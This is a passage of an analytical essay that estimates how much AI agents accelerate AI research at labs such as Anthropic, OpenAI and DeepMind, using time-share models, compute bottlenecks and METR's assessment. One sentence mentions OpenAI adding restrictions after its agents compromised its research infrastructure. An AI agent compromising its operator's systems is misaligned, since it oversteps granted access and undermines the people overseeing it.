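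The general formula already allows for some of this, because each extra piece of work that AI speeds up adds less than the one before. For the invented team at σ = 0.5, the work it now does in a week would have taken 2.82 weeks without AI, but the labour speedup is only 2.58. The gap is much larger if σ is 1, coding takes half the time and becomes eight times as fast, and nothing else speeds up. A week's work would then have taken 4.5 weeks without AI, but the labour speedup is 2.83. So the gap between speed and value that METR (2026) found in its survey of technical workers doesn't prove that people are wasting time.

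Kwa uses the same reasoning to put a minimum value on optional work. If AI makes a dashboard 25 times as fast to build, a sensible researcher will build it only if it is worth at least 1/25 as much, per hour of work replaced, as the code they would otherwise write by hand. The dashboard is worth something, but far less than the time it would have taken to build by hand.

But people don't always use their time sensibly. Kwa notes that coding with agents is fun, and Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* adds that staff may use AI as much as possible to learn how it works or to test their company's product. A reader objected that the quality of Anthropic's code would have to have dropped a lot for the extra code to be worth so little, since developers are responsible for what they submit. Well-written code can still be worth little to the project, though.

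AI may also speed up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa tested this by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes kinds that can't easily replace each other. If half of the old coding time went on each, a 22.6-fold speedup for low-stakes code and a 2.8-fold speedup for high-stakes code would produce the eightfold rise in output. The labour speedup would then be 2.49 instead of 2.83. This correction is fairly small given how much the two speedups differ, so padding and unneeded work are bigger threats to his estimate.

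### Better ideas

Time shares can be used to estimate how much a team would gain by planning faster, but not how much it would gain by planning better. If choosing ideas takes 2% of the time, making it instant speeds up a fixed mix of research by about 2%. But if AI raised the fraction of experiments that lead to an improvement from one in ten to one in five, the team would get twice as many improvements from the same hours, on top of any labour speedup. Changing σ can't capture this, because the formula only includes how much of each activity a team does, not how well the team does it.

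Teams may spend little time on planning even if better judgement would bring very large gains, because more hours don't necessarily produce better choices. A researcher with mediocre taste may pick much the same experiment after a week of thought as after a day.

The multiplier can also be below 1. If a team lets agents choose its experiments and the success rate halves, running experiments twice as fast only gives the team as many successes as before. AI could raise or lower the multiplier, since the best models are better than experts at choosing experiments for a given problem but worse than people at picking the proposals that researchers prefer.

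In *Does AI speed up research?*, Iyer considers taste the weak link in research and cites a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR that compares research to picking apples. An agent is like a cheap robot that can pick every apple up to a certain height. As of March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work, but running the same agent again didn't produce a second week's worth. Cheap experiments would then replace taste quite well at first, but very poorly once agents had found the improvements within their reach, so σ would fall as a team relied more on such experiments.

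A better model can find harder ideas, and Codex has already helped with ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra. If new models arrive before teams run out of easy ideas, the limit may not constrain them for long. Extra experiments also need chips, however good the ideas are.

### Tasks that vanish

Some slow human tasks, such as writing memos for colleagues, may disappear rather than get faster. Jones and Tonetti handle a similar problem by defining tasks broadly. "Till the soil" has always been a farming task, though people first did it by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. Writing memos is likewise one way of getting results to the people who need them, so if the memos disappear, that broader activity has become faster.

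With narrow categories, removing a vanished task from the list is better than treating it as instant. Both methods give the same answer under Amdahl's law, but at σ = 1 an instant task would make research infinitely fast, which is implausible for a task like writing memos. Suppose half of the invented team's 15 hours of coordination become unnecessary. Removing those 7.5 hours raises the labour speedup from 2.33 to 2.77 at σ = 0, from 2.58 to 3.04 at σ = 0.5, and from 2.84 to 3.31 at σ = 1. The gain is almost the same at all three values, and it is large for a task that took only 7.5% of the original time because AI had already shortened most of the other work.

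New tasks can have the opposite effect. Jones and Tonetti point out that when tasks are poor substitutes, adding one can reduce output because it may become another weak link. The restrictions OpenAI added after its agents compromised its research infrastructure may have reduced output this way. For the invented team with a fixed mix of work, about seven hours of new checks per project would cancel the gain from needing less coordination.

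## Waiting for experiments and the limits of computing power

A labour speedup applies only to the hours people work, but research also takes time when nobody is working, mostly because an experiment is running. Suppose a project takes 20 days, with 12 days of work and 8 days of unavoidable waiting for training runs. A labour speedup of 2.33, which the invented team reached with a fixed mix of work, cuts the work to about 5.1 days. The project then takes about 13.1 days, so it finishes 1.52 times as fast. Even if the work took no time, the project would still take 8 days, so no labour speedup can make it more than 2.5 times as fast.

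AI can shorten some avoidable waits. If a run crashes at 7 p.m. on Friday and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, the project loses 62 hours. An agent that restarts the run at once saves nearly all of that time, although it saves the researcher only a few minutes of work. Elapsed time can therefore fall by more than you would predict from the labour speedup.

### Filling the wait with other projects

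Researchers can also work on other projects while they wait. Before AI, a researcher with 12 days of work in each 20-day project could stay busy by running an average of 1.7 projects at once. With AI, each project needs only 5.1 days of work out of 13.1, so staying busy takes about 2.6 projects at once. A researcher who can keep track of that many will finish 2.33 times as many projects a year, and waiting will not reduce their output.

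A researcher can't overlap projects when each one depends on the result of the one before. Five such projects used to take 100 days and would now take 66, however many other projects the researcher has going. Overlapping projects also need more chips. If the company's cluster was already busy 80% of the time, it can handle only 1.25 times as many runs, and any beyond that will wait in the queue.

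The longest wait is for the final training of a new flagship model, which can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues in their paper on intelligence explosions. A company can work on the next model in the meantime, but it won't yet know how well its latest ideas worked at full size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes training time and the fixed supply of chips as the two major obstacles to an intelligence explosion, but says there are plausible ways around both. For example, Chan and colleagues suggest improving the same model through post-training instead of starting again.

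### Many agents and one fast researcher

Redwood Research distinguishes between serial and parallel labour. The labour speedup is serial because it refers to the same staff doing everything faster. Parallel labour means more staff working at normal speed, which is closer to what a company gets when it runs more agents. Redwood considers a parallel increase much less useful than an equal serial increase. If output grows with the square root of headcount, for example, a company needs nine times as many researchers to match one whose researchers work three times as fast.

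In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that extra researchers help only as far as a company can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results. This is because two research teams that discover the same algorithm have achieved no more than one, whereas two factories can make twice as many robots as one by doing the same thing. Experiments add to the problem because many of their steps have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run at the same time, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each experiment.

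AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people in some ways. A new agent can start with all of its colleagues' knowledge and can read their code and logs without any training. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

How much extra parallel labour speeds up research matters a lot for forecasts of full automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches top researchers at today's running costs, a single company could run the equivalent of at least two million of them. Companies now employ thousands of researchers. For a company with 2,000, parallel labour would grow a thousandfold, which the square-root rule converts to a 32-fold serial speedup. Trammell doubts that any such rule holds for increases this large, because people or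 agents can usefully do only so much research at once. He proposes a test in which ever larger groups of agents get the same amount of time to work on the same problem, such as making a small language model called NanoGPT cheaper to train. The results would show when extra agents start to repeat each other's work.

### What five researchers expected from unlimited labour

In March 2025, Forethought published interviews about a scenario that separates labour from computing power more sharply than any real company can. The five interviewees were current or former employees of leading AI companies. They imagined that their employer had 30 AI copies of each employee, each as skilled as the original and thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking in total. The copies ran on separate chips, and the compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate.

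Each researcher first estimated how much faster one of their past projects would have gone. They then estimated how quickly the company would make several years' worth of normal progress, and how much various improvements would speed up the experimental part of a project. The table shows their answers converted into speedups.

| Researcher | Past project | Overall progress | Experiments without bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible |
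|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5–3 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2–10 | 3.3 | 1.5–2 | Less than removing bugs | More than removing bugs |
| 3 | 8–11, perhaps far more | 20 | 2–5 | 2–4 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5–10 | 2–5 | 2–5 | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | No figure | 3–10 | 1.05 | 1.1–1.15 | 1.15–1.2 |

Forethought summarises the researchers' overall estimates as a speedup of 2 to 20 times, though the researchers stressed how unsure they were. Even the highest figure is far below the 900-fold increase in thinking. Most of the researchers said the speedup would be limited because experiments would still take time and chips. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute.

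The researchers also disagreed about whether the acceleration would last. Researcher 4 expected three years of progress to take under four months but ten years of progress to take three or four years, so the pace would drop sharply after the first few months. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the pace to rise over time.

The interviews took place in March 2024, before coding agents were in common use. Forethought found the interviewees through its own contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. One interviewee also pointed out that the scenario is unrealistic because it gives AI the same mix of skills as people.

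### Getting more from each experiment

A company with a fixed number of chips can still learn more by wasting fewer runs. Suppose half of all runs are useless, and an agent watching them can tell which ones by the time they are a quarter done. Stopping those runs then saves 37.5% of the compute, so the same chips can run 1.6 times as many experiments.

Removing bugs helps in a similar way. One of Forethought's interviewees counted a flawless experiment as a bug if the researcher later realises that the question was misguided. Avoiding these mistakes could save many more runs than fixing code errors would. Removing bugs would help less with the largest runs, because teams usually test the code at small scale first and catch most errors there.

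The interviewees disagreed most about how much could be gained by choosing better experiments. One thought that good researchers already choose well and that noise in the results limits further improvement. Another suggested that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, in which case a company that got better at picking them could gain a lot. AI can also think longer before using any compute. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments and found it 1.38 times as efficient with compute, but the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes the possibility of no gain.

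Running smaller experiments could save the most compute. In the sparse attention project, a model a tenth of the size, trained on the same amount of text, needs roughly a tenth of the compute, so the team could test ten patterns with the compute for one full-size test. But the best pattern in a small model may not be the best in a large one. One interviewee gave the example of training models on human ratings of their answers. This works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-2, so a company that tested it only on small models might have dropped it.

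These gains overlap, so multiplying them greatly overstates their combined effect. For example, if better design makes a run unnecessary, fixing bugs in that run saves nothing more. Researcher 3's lowest figures for fewer bugs, better design and smaller runs multiply to 40, twice the researcher's own estimate for overall progress.

Some improvements need few experiments. One interviewee mentioned better prompts and specialised versions of existing models, where companies lack skilled people more than chips. If AI makes labour cheap, companies will probably do more of this work, and progress will depend less on experiment compute than it does now.

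### From labour speedup to progress speedup

Redwood Research converts a labour speedup into a progress speedup in two steps. It reasons that if researchers worked *X* times as fast and had *X* times as much experiment compute, research would go *X* times as fast. It then guesses how much of this comes from each:

research speedup = *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

Here *L* is the labour speedup and *C* is experiment compute as a multiple of what the company would otherwise have. If AI doesn't change the amount of compute, *C* is 1, and a labour speedup of 4 makes research about 2.15 times as fast.

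The second step accounts for the part of progress that comes from using more chips to train the final model, since faster researchers don't speed up that part. Redwood attributes about a third of progress to the extra chips and two thirds to research, so the progress speedup is 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75. The table applies both steps to labour speedups from earlier estimates.

| Labour speedup | Where it comes from | Research speedup | Progress speedup |
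|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Redwood Research's guess for Anthropic | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| 2.33 | The invented team, with a fixed mix of work | 1.59 | 1.39 |
| 2.83 | Kwa's estimate before corrections | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| 10 | Cotra's very uncertain estimate for Anthropic | 3.55 | 2.70 |

Some published conversions stop after the first step. Kwa, for example, says that a twofold speedup of research and development takes a labour speedup of about 3.5. Doubling overall progress takes a labour speedup of about 5.3 under Redwood's full method. Both figures rely on the same formula and differ only in the definition of progress.

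Setting *C* to 1 means that AI doesn't add to the company's compute, though the company may still get new chips for other reasons. Kwa puts the growth in compute at threefold a year, which by the formula makes research effort 1.6 times as effective each year without any help from AI. If compute grew eightfold in two years and the labour speedup reached 3.5, research effort would rise about fivefold, but only a factor of two would come from AI. Progress would speed up by less than research effort, because new ideas also get harder to find. A company could still see very fast progress while truthfully reporting that AI had only doubled the pace of its research.

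Agents also use chips that could have run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the share. If it rose from 0.1% to 10%, experiments would have lost about a tenth of their chips, and research would be about 5% slower than the labour speedup alone implies.

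The same labour speedup could also produce different amounts of progress depending on which kind of work AI speeds up. A reader of Redwood Research's blog noted that staff who worked faster without AI would write less code than normal staff with AI, and would do more other work. If AI mostly produces more code, the company will have more experiments to run and may run short of chips sooner, whereas if AI mostly helps people think, they may need fewer experiments.

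### Five, eight or forty times

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic said that surveyed staff estimated their productivity gain at about fourfold. It said that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain "roughly an order of magnitude larger", or about 40-fold. Redwood estimates that doubling the pace would take a gain of only about fivefold. It believes that a more elaborate model by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, would give about eightfold.

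The difference matters because Anthropic uses a doubling of progress as its threshold for dramatic acceleration when it assesses the risks of automated research. A fourfold labour speedup is nearly enough to reach that threshold if the true conversion is 5, but falls far short if it is 40.

Redwood's main complaint was that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what "fourfold" meant, because the system card didn't define productivity and Anthropic had published almost nothing about the survey at the time. If the figure was a labour speedup, Redwood would have cut its median forecast of the time until AI could do all of a company's coding from four years to about 1.3. It thought this interpretation very unlikely, and believed that well-informed Anthropic staff would put the labour speedup closer to 1.5 than to 4. It wanted Anthropic to publish the survey question, say how long people spent answering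 it, and ideally let a third party run such surveys.

The survey may have measured something else, such as how much longer people's current tasks would take without AI, and that could explain part of the gap. Suppose an answer of 4 corresponds to a true labour speedup of 1.55, which is Redwood's guess, and the logarithms of the two numbers stay in the same proportion as they rise. An answer of 40 would then correspond to a labour speedup of only 3.2, which isn't enough to double progress even by Redwood's method. If so, Anthropic's figure is too low.

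If the survey did measure the labour speedup, the gap must come from assumptions about labour and compute. Redwood considers exponents for labour from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The share of progress that comes from research is also uncertain. The table shows the labour speedup needed to double overall progress for different values of the exponent and the research share.

| Share of progress from research | Labour exponent 0.7 | Labour exponent 0.55 | Labour exponent 0.3 |
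|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.7 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Two thirds | 3.7 | 5.3 | 21 |
| Half | 4.8 | 7.4 | 39 |

A share of one half is realistic. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that better algorithms cut the training compute needed for the same level of capability by a factor of 3 to 10 each year, while the training compute used grew by a factor of 4 to 5 each year. These rates imply that algorithms account for roughly 40–60% of progress, although there is little data on training compute since 2024. With a share of one half and Redwood's own exponent, the answer is close to the AI Futures Project's 8. Reaching Anthropic's 40 also requires an exponent near 0.3, at the bottom of the range that Redwood finds plausible.

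Budgets offer another way to estimate the exponent. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its money to get as much research as possible, the share it spends on each input equals that input's exponent. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If research provides two thirds of progress, an exponent of one third would put the doubling point at about 16. But salaries reflect the value of hiring more people, and making the same people faster is worth more, so the true exponent is probably higher and the doubling point lower.

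Forethought's interviews provide a rough check on these estimates. If 30 copies count as the square root of 30, the interview scenario is a serial labour speedup of about 164. Redwood's method converts that to a progress speedup of 11, or 3.4 to 24 with exponents from 0.3 to 0.7. The interviewees gave a similar range of 2 to 20. The check is weak because there were only five interviewees and Redwood warns that its formula may fail for changes of more than about 30-fold.

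### How well labour can replace chips

Redwood's formula assumes that σ, this time for labour and compute instead of different activities, is 1. At lower values, a fixed supply of chips sets a ceiling. With compute held constant, the general version is:

research speedup = (0.55 × *L*^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.45)^(σ/(σ−1))

If research again provides two thirds of progress, doubling overall progress at σ = 0.7 takes a labour speedup of 8 instead of 5.3, and even unlimited labour would multiply overall progress by at most 4.6. At σ = 0.55 the required speedup is 50, and below about 0.53 no labour speedup is enough. A modest change in σ can therefore explain the whole gap between Redwood and Anthropic without any change in the exponents.

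The value of 0.7 is a common stand-in taken from manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate for AI research. Manufacturing may be a poor guide, since better planning can let researchers learn far more from a fixed set of chips.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure σ for AI companies. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years from 2014 to 2024, a period when computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying a lot more compute per employee, the two inputs are probably easy to substitute for each other. The paper estimates σ at 2.58, which would mean that labour replaces compute very well.

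They then allowed for the growing size of leading models. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the latest model, each one needs more compute every year, and its price has risen faster than wages despite cheaper chips. When they measured compute by how many experiments of this size it could run, they estimated σ at about zero. A labour speedup of about 4 would double overall progress if σ is 2.58, but if σ is zero, extra labour would add nothing unless the company could also run more experiments.

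The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two sources may define research differently. A wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimates of σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially sensitive to this because a fixed ratio implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

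*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as depending on experiment compute and existing algorithms, with no separate term for labour. In this model, AI that made researchers ten times as fast wouldn't speed up progress at all. That is hard to reconcile with Forethought's interviews, in which even the most cautious researcher expected some acceleration from labour alone.

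Computing power limits research much less if small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and that AI might find better ways to do this. They add that more efficient algorithms don't remove the limit by themselves. If an algorithm halves the compute needed for both experiments and flagship models, and the company uses the freed compute to train a better flagship, a full-size experiment still takes up the same share of its compute.

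AI companies could learn more about σ by experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly giving some teams more staff and others more chips, or, more cheaply, varying how many agents each team can use. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. By Redwood's formula, doubling researchers' speed would make research 1.46 times as fast, and doubling compute would make it 1.37 times as fast. If σ is close to zero, doubling only one of them would achieve almost nothing. Managers' estimates for twice the researchers should be somewhat below 1.46 even if the formula is right, because hiring twice as many people is worth less than doubling everyone's speed. Their estimates for doubling both would help to show how much is lost in dividing up the work, since without such losses, twice the staff and twice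 the chips should produce twice the research.

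## Comparing the estimates with measured speedups

Another way to estimate a progress speedup is to compare how fast a company's models improve now with how fast they improved before AI helped much. This method doesn't use time shares, so it is an independent check on estimates built from activities. In autumn 2026, METR measured the change at Anthropic, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI published figures about their own research.

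Earlier estimates suggest a modest speedup. Redwood Research's method for converting a labour speedup into a progress speedup gives about 1.2 from Redwood's own guess for Anthropic and about 1.4 from Kwa's central estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

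METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data, from August 12 to October 29. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there during that period. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw the scores of unreleased models but did not try the models.

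METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. A rise in a model's score from 90% to 95% is a small improvement if the last questions are slightly harder than the others, and a large one if they are much harder. Under other reasonable assumptions, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

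The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR offers two explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Only the first explanation would mean that 1.9 is too high.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so progress on open-ended work may have sped up less.

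METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. That caveat fits Anthropic's automation index, in which Claude still led under 1% of the work in February 2026. The staff METR interviewed disagreed about the cause. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

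If METR's guess is right, AI has not quite doubled the pace. AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and other factors for the remaining 0.18. Without AI, Anthropic's models would be improving at 1.18 times the old rate, so the progress speedup from AI would be 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6.

### The redactions and "not yet by a factor of 2"

Readers can't check most of this reasoning. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster, which is plausible because competitors could use a list of the changes that sped up its research.

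The redacted evidence might not settle the question, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. The public has to rely heavily on METR's judgement, so METR's ties to Anthropic matter more than usual. METR took no payment for the work apart from free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

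METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed 2. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

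The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for dramatic acceleration at a doubling of the pace, if AI plausibly caused it. But nobody can measure the pace precisely enough to tell a 1.97-fold increase from a 2.03-fold one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR thinks the public report understated the acceleration overall.

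Cotra explains that the policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, not with what the pace would be now without AI. If other factors have also sped up research, a company can double its old pace with a progress speedup from AI well below 2. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

AI may have caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks. After METR's report came out, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in a post added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that Anthropic's acceleration may have come from large-scale training in reasoning, which OpenAI began earlier. OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's scores showed a similar change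 in late 2025.

This explanation fits the start of the acceleration better than METR's, and METR agrees that other factors were important then. It's harder to judge whether reasoning training could have kept the pace high through October 2026, because the evidence that led METR to credit AI is redacted.

A single large advance could also look like a faster trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits quite well. But a jump alone doesn't fit. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could have suggested a jump with no lasting change in pace, but the unreleased models METR added rule this out.

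### A steady trend at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

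The 88% is a share of code changes, so it doesn't measure how much time people spent. If coding takes 40% of researchers' time, and 12% of that work now takes no time, the labour speedup is 1.05. AI presumably helps with the other changes too. If it halved the time for all coding, the labour speedup would be 1.25 and the progress speedup about 1.09 by Redwood's method. An index based on a handful of models could easily miss a 9% change in pace. DeepMind's result is therefore evidence against a doubling of the pace at DeepMind, but it is compatible with AI saving researchers a lot of time.

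The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that agents and developers finished one complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier. A typical research project probably gains less, because migrations move existing code to a new system and developers can often test the result against the old version.

A few weeks after the October report, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) in The News International. He gave no number, and he may have been referring to newer models than the report covered.

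Both statements could also be true of the same period. New ideas get harder to find, so progress might have slowed without AI. If progress would have fallen to 80% of its old pace and AI kept it at 100%, the index would show no acceleration, but the progress speedup would be 1.25. This may also hide some of AI's contribution at Anthropic, because METR compared Anthropic's progress with the past rather than with a company that had no AI.

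### Agent workdays and headcount at OpenAI

OpenAI's runtime figures, 3.1 agent workdays per human workday in August and 5.7 per researcher per day in October, are much larger than any of these speedups. But Popular AI points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) that such figures measure how long agents run, not what they discover. OpenAI's November report lists agent use as an input to research and lists experiments and capability scores as outputs.

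OpenAI's headcount survey comes closer to measuring what agents are worth. The median respondent would trade 40% of their team for three months of access. If the alternative is having no agents, that respondent values six people with agents as much as ten without them.

At October's average, six researchers would have about 34 agent workdays a day between them. If these make up for four missing colleagues, it takes between eight and nine agent workdays to replace one human workday. This estimate is rough because respondents may not use agents as much as the average researcher does.

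The survey also implies a labour speedup. If a team's output is proportional to its size, six people have to work 1.67 times as fast to match ten. If output grows only with the square root of headcount, they have to work 1.29 times as fast, because the four extra people would have added less. Redwood's method converts these figures to progress speedups of about 1.2 and 1.1.

Respondents may have undervalued the agents because people dislike losing colleagues. They may also have overvalued them, since a team can manage for three months without expertise that it would need over a year. A smaller team would also have more chips per person, which makes the trade look better than the agents alone would justify. Respondents gave opinions about a hypothetical trade, so the survey doesn't measure how fast OpenAI's models have improved.

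*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) treats OpenAI's data as evidence against METR's conclusion. Researchers' use of coding tools had risen by about 900% since July, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had nearly doubled progress at Anthropic, its effect at OpenAI should also be large.

The objection has some merit, but a shortage of chips could also keep the number of experiments flat. If agents helped researchers pick better experiments, the same number would produce more progress. OpenAI said in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of agent use and research activity, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

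OpenAI's models do show one sign of acceleration. In November, METR published an analysis that found their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had recently begun to improve faster. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests, without claiming to know, that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. Such a burst of delayed progress would look much like a speedup from AI.

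### What a doubling would require

Cotra works backwards from METR's doubling to estimate that Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast. If more training compute doesn't explain the doubling, better algorithms must. Because algorithms are only one source of progress, they must improve more than twice as fast, and Cotra puts the necessary rate at two to three times the old one. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of that multiple, or four to nine times.

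Cotra then raises the required labour speedup to about ten, because a company that makes progress twice as fast also uses up the easy improvements twice as fast. The labour speedup must therefore keep growing to hold the new pace. This is a good reason to expect the requirement to rise over time, but it is uncertain how much it would rise after only a few months of help from AI.

The number is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, answered with emoji, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In April, staff had reported a fourfold gain, and Redwood guessed that the real gain was 1.55-fold. If staff still exaggerate as much as Redwood suspected then, an answer of 12 corresponds to a labour speedup of only about 2.2.

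Under Redwood's method, which gives labour slightly more weight than compute, a progress speedup of 2 requires a labour speedup of 5.3. The progress speedup of 1.6 that follows from METR's 80% guess requires a labour speedup of about 3.3.

The table shows what these estimates would mean for the invented team that used to spend 100 hours on a project. The middle column of speedups is based on fairly generous readings of the public evidence, except for running experiments and analysis, where it contains assumptions because nobody has published a usable figure. Each of the last two columns shows one of many combinations of speedups that would reach its target if the mix of work stayed fixed.

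| Activity | Hours before AI | Generous reading of public evidence | One way to reach 1.6 | One way to reach 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 2.3 | 8 | 15 |
| Running and monitoring | 15 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Analysis | 15 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Ideas | 10 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Reading | 5 | 1.9 | 3 | 5 |
| Coordination | 15 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Labour speedup | | 1.8 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Progress speedup | | 1.26 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

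Even a generous reading of the public evidence therefore supports a progress speedup of only about 1.26 for this team. Different time shares wouldn't raise it to 2, because if every activity went 2.3 times as fast, the upper end of the estimate for coding, the progress speedup would still be 1.39.

Very fast coding isn't enough either. If some activities go ten times as fast and the others take as long as before, the fast activities must have taken 77% of the original time to produce a progress speedup of 1.6, and 90% to produce 2. Coding, running experiments and reading take only 60% of this team's time, and even adding analysis brings the total to only 75%.

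### How plausible the required speedups are

Coding eight times as fast would be the easiest of these requirements to meet. The range of 1.1 to 2.3 came from the success rates of OpenAI's agents, and Anthropic may have better agents or spend less time checking their work. Coding 15 times as fast would leave less than three of the original 40 hours to instruct the agents and to review and repair their work.

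Analysis is a bigger problem, because it would have to go five times as fast for the speedup to reach 2, and no model in Epoch AI's November test met the standard for an employee's work on any task. Agents can find the cause of a crash very quickly, but a researcher may still need hours to decide whether an improvement is real. Anthropic's internal models are better than the ones outsiders can test, which may explain some of the difference.

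There is also no evidence that AI has made coordination twice as fast. If coordination took as long as before and the other speedups in the last column stayed the same, the progress speedup would fall from 2 to about 1.7.

Reorganising the work around the fast activities wouldn't close the gap between 1.26 and 1.6. With the middle column's speedups, the labour speedup is 1.82 if the mix of work is fixed and 1.94 at σ = 1, where activities can replace each other quite easily. Changing the mix makes little difference because none of these speedups is very large.

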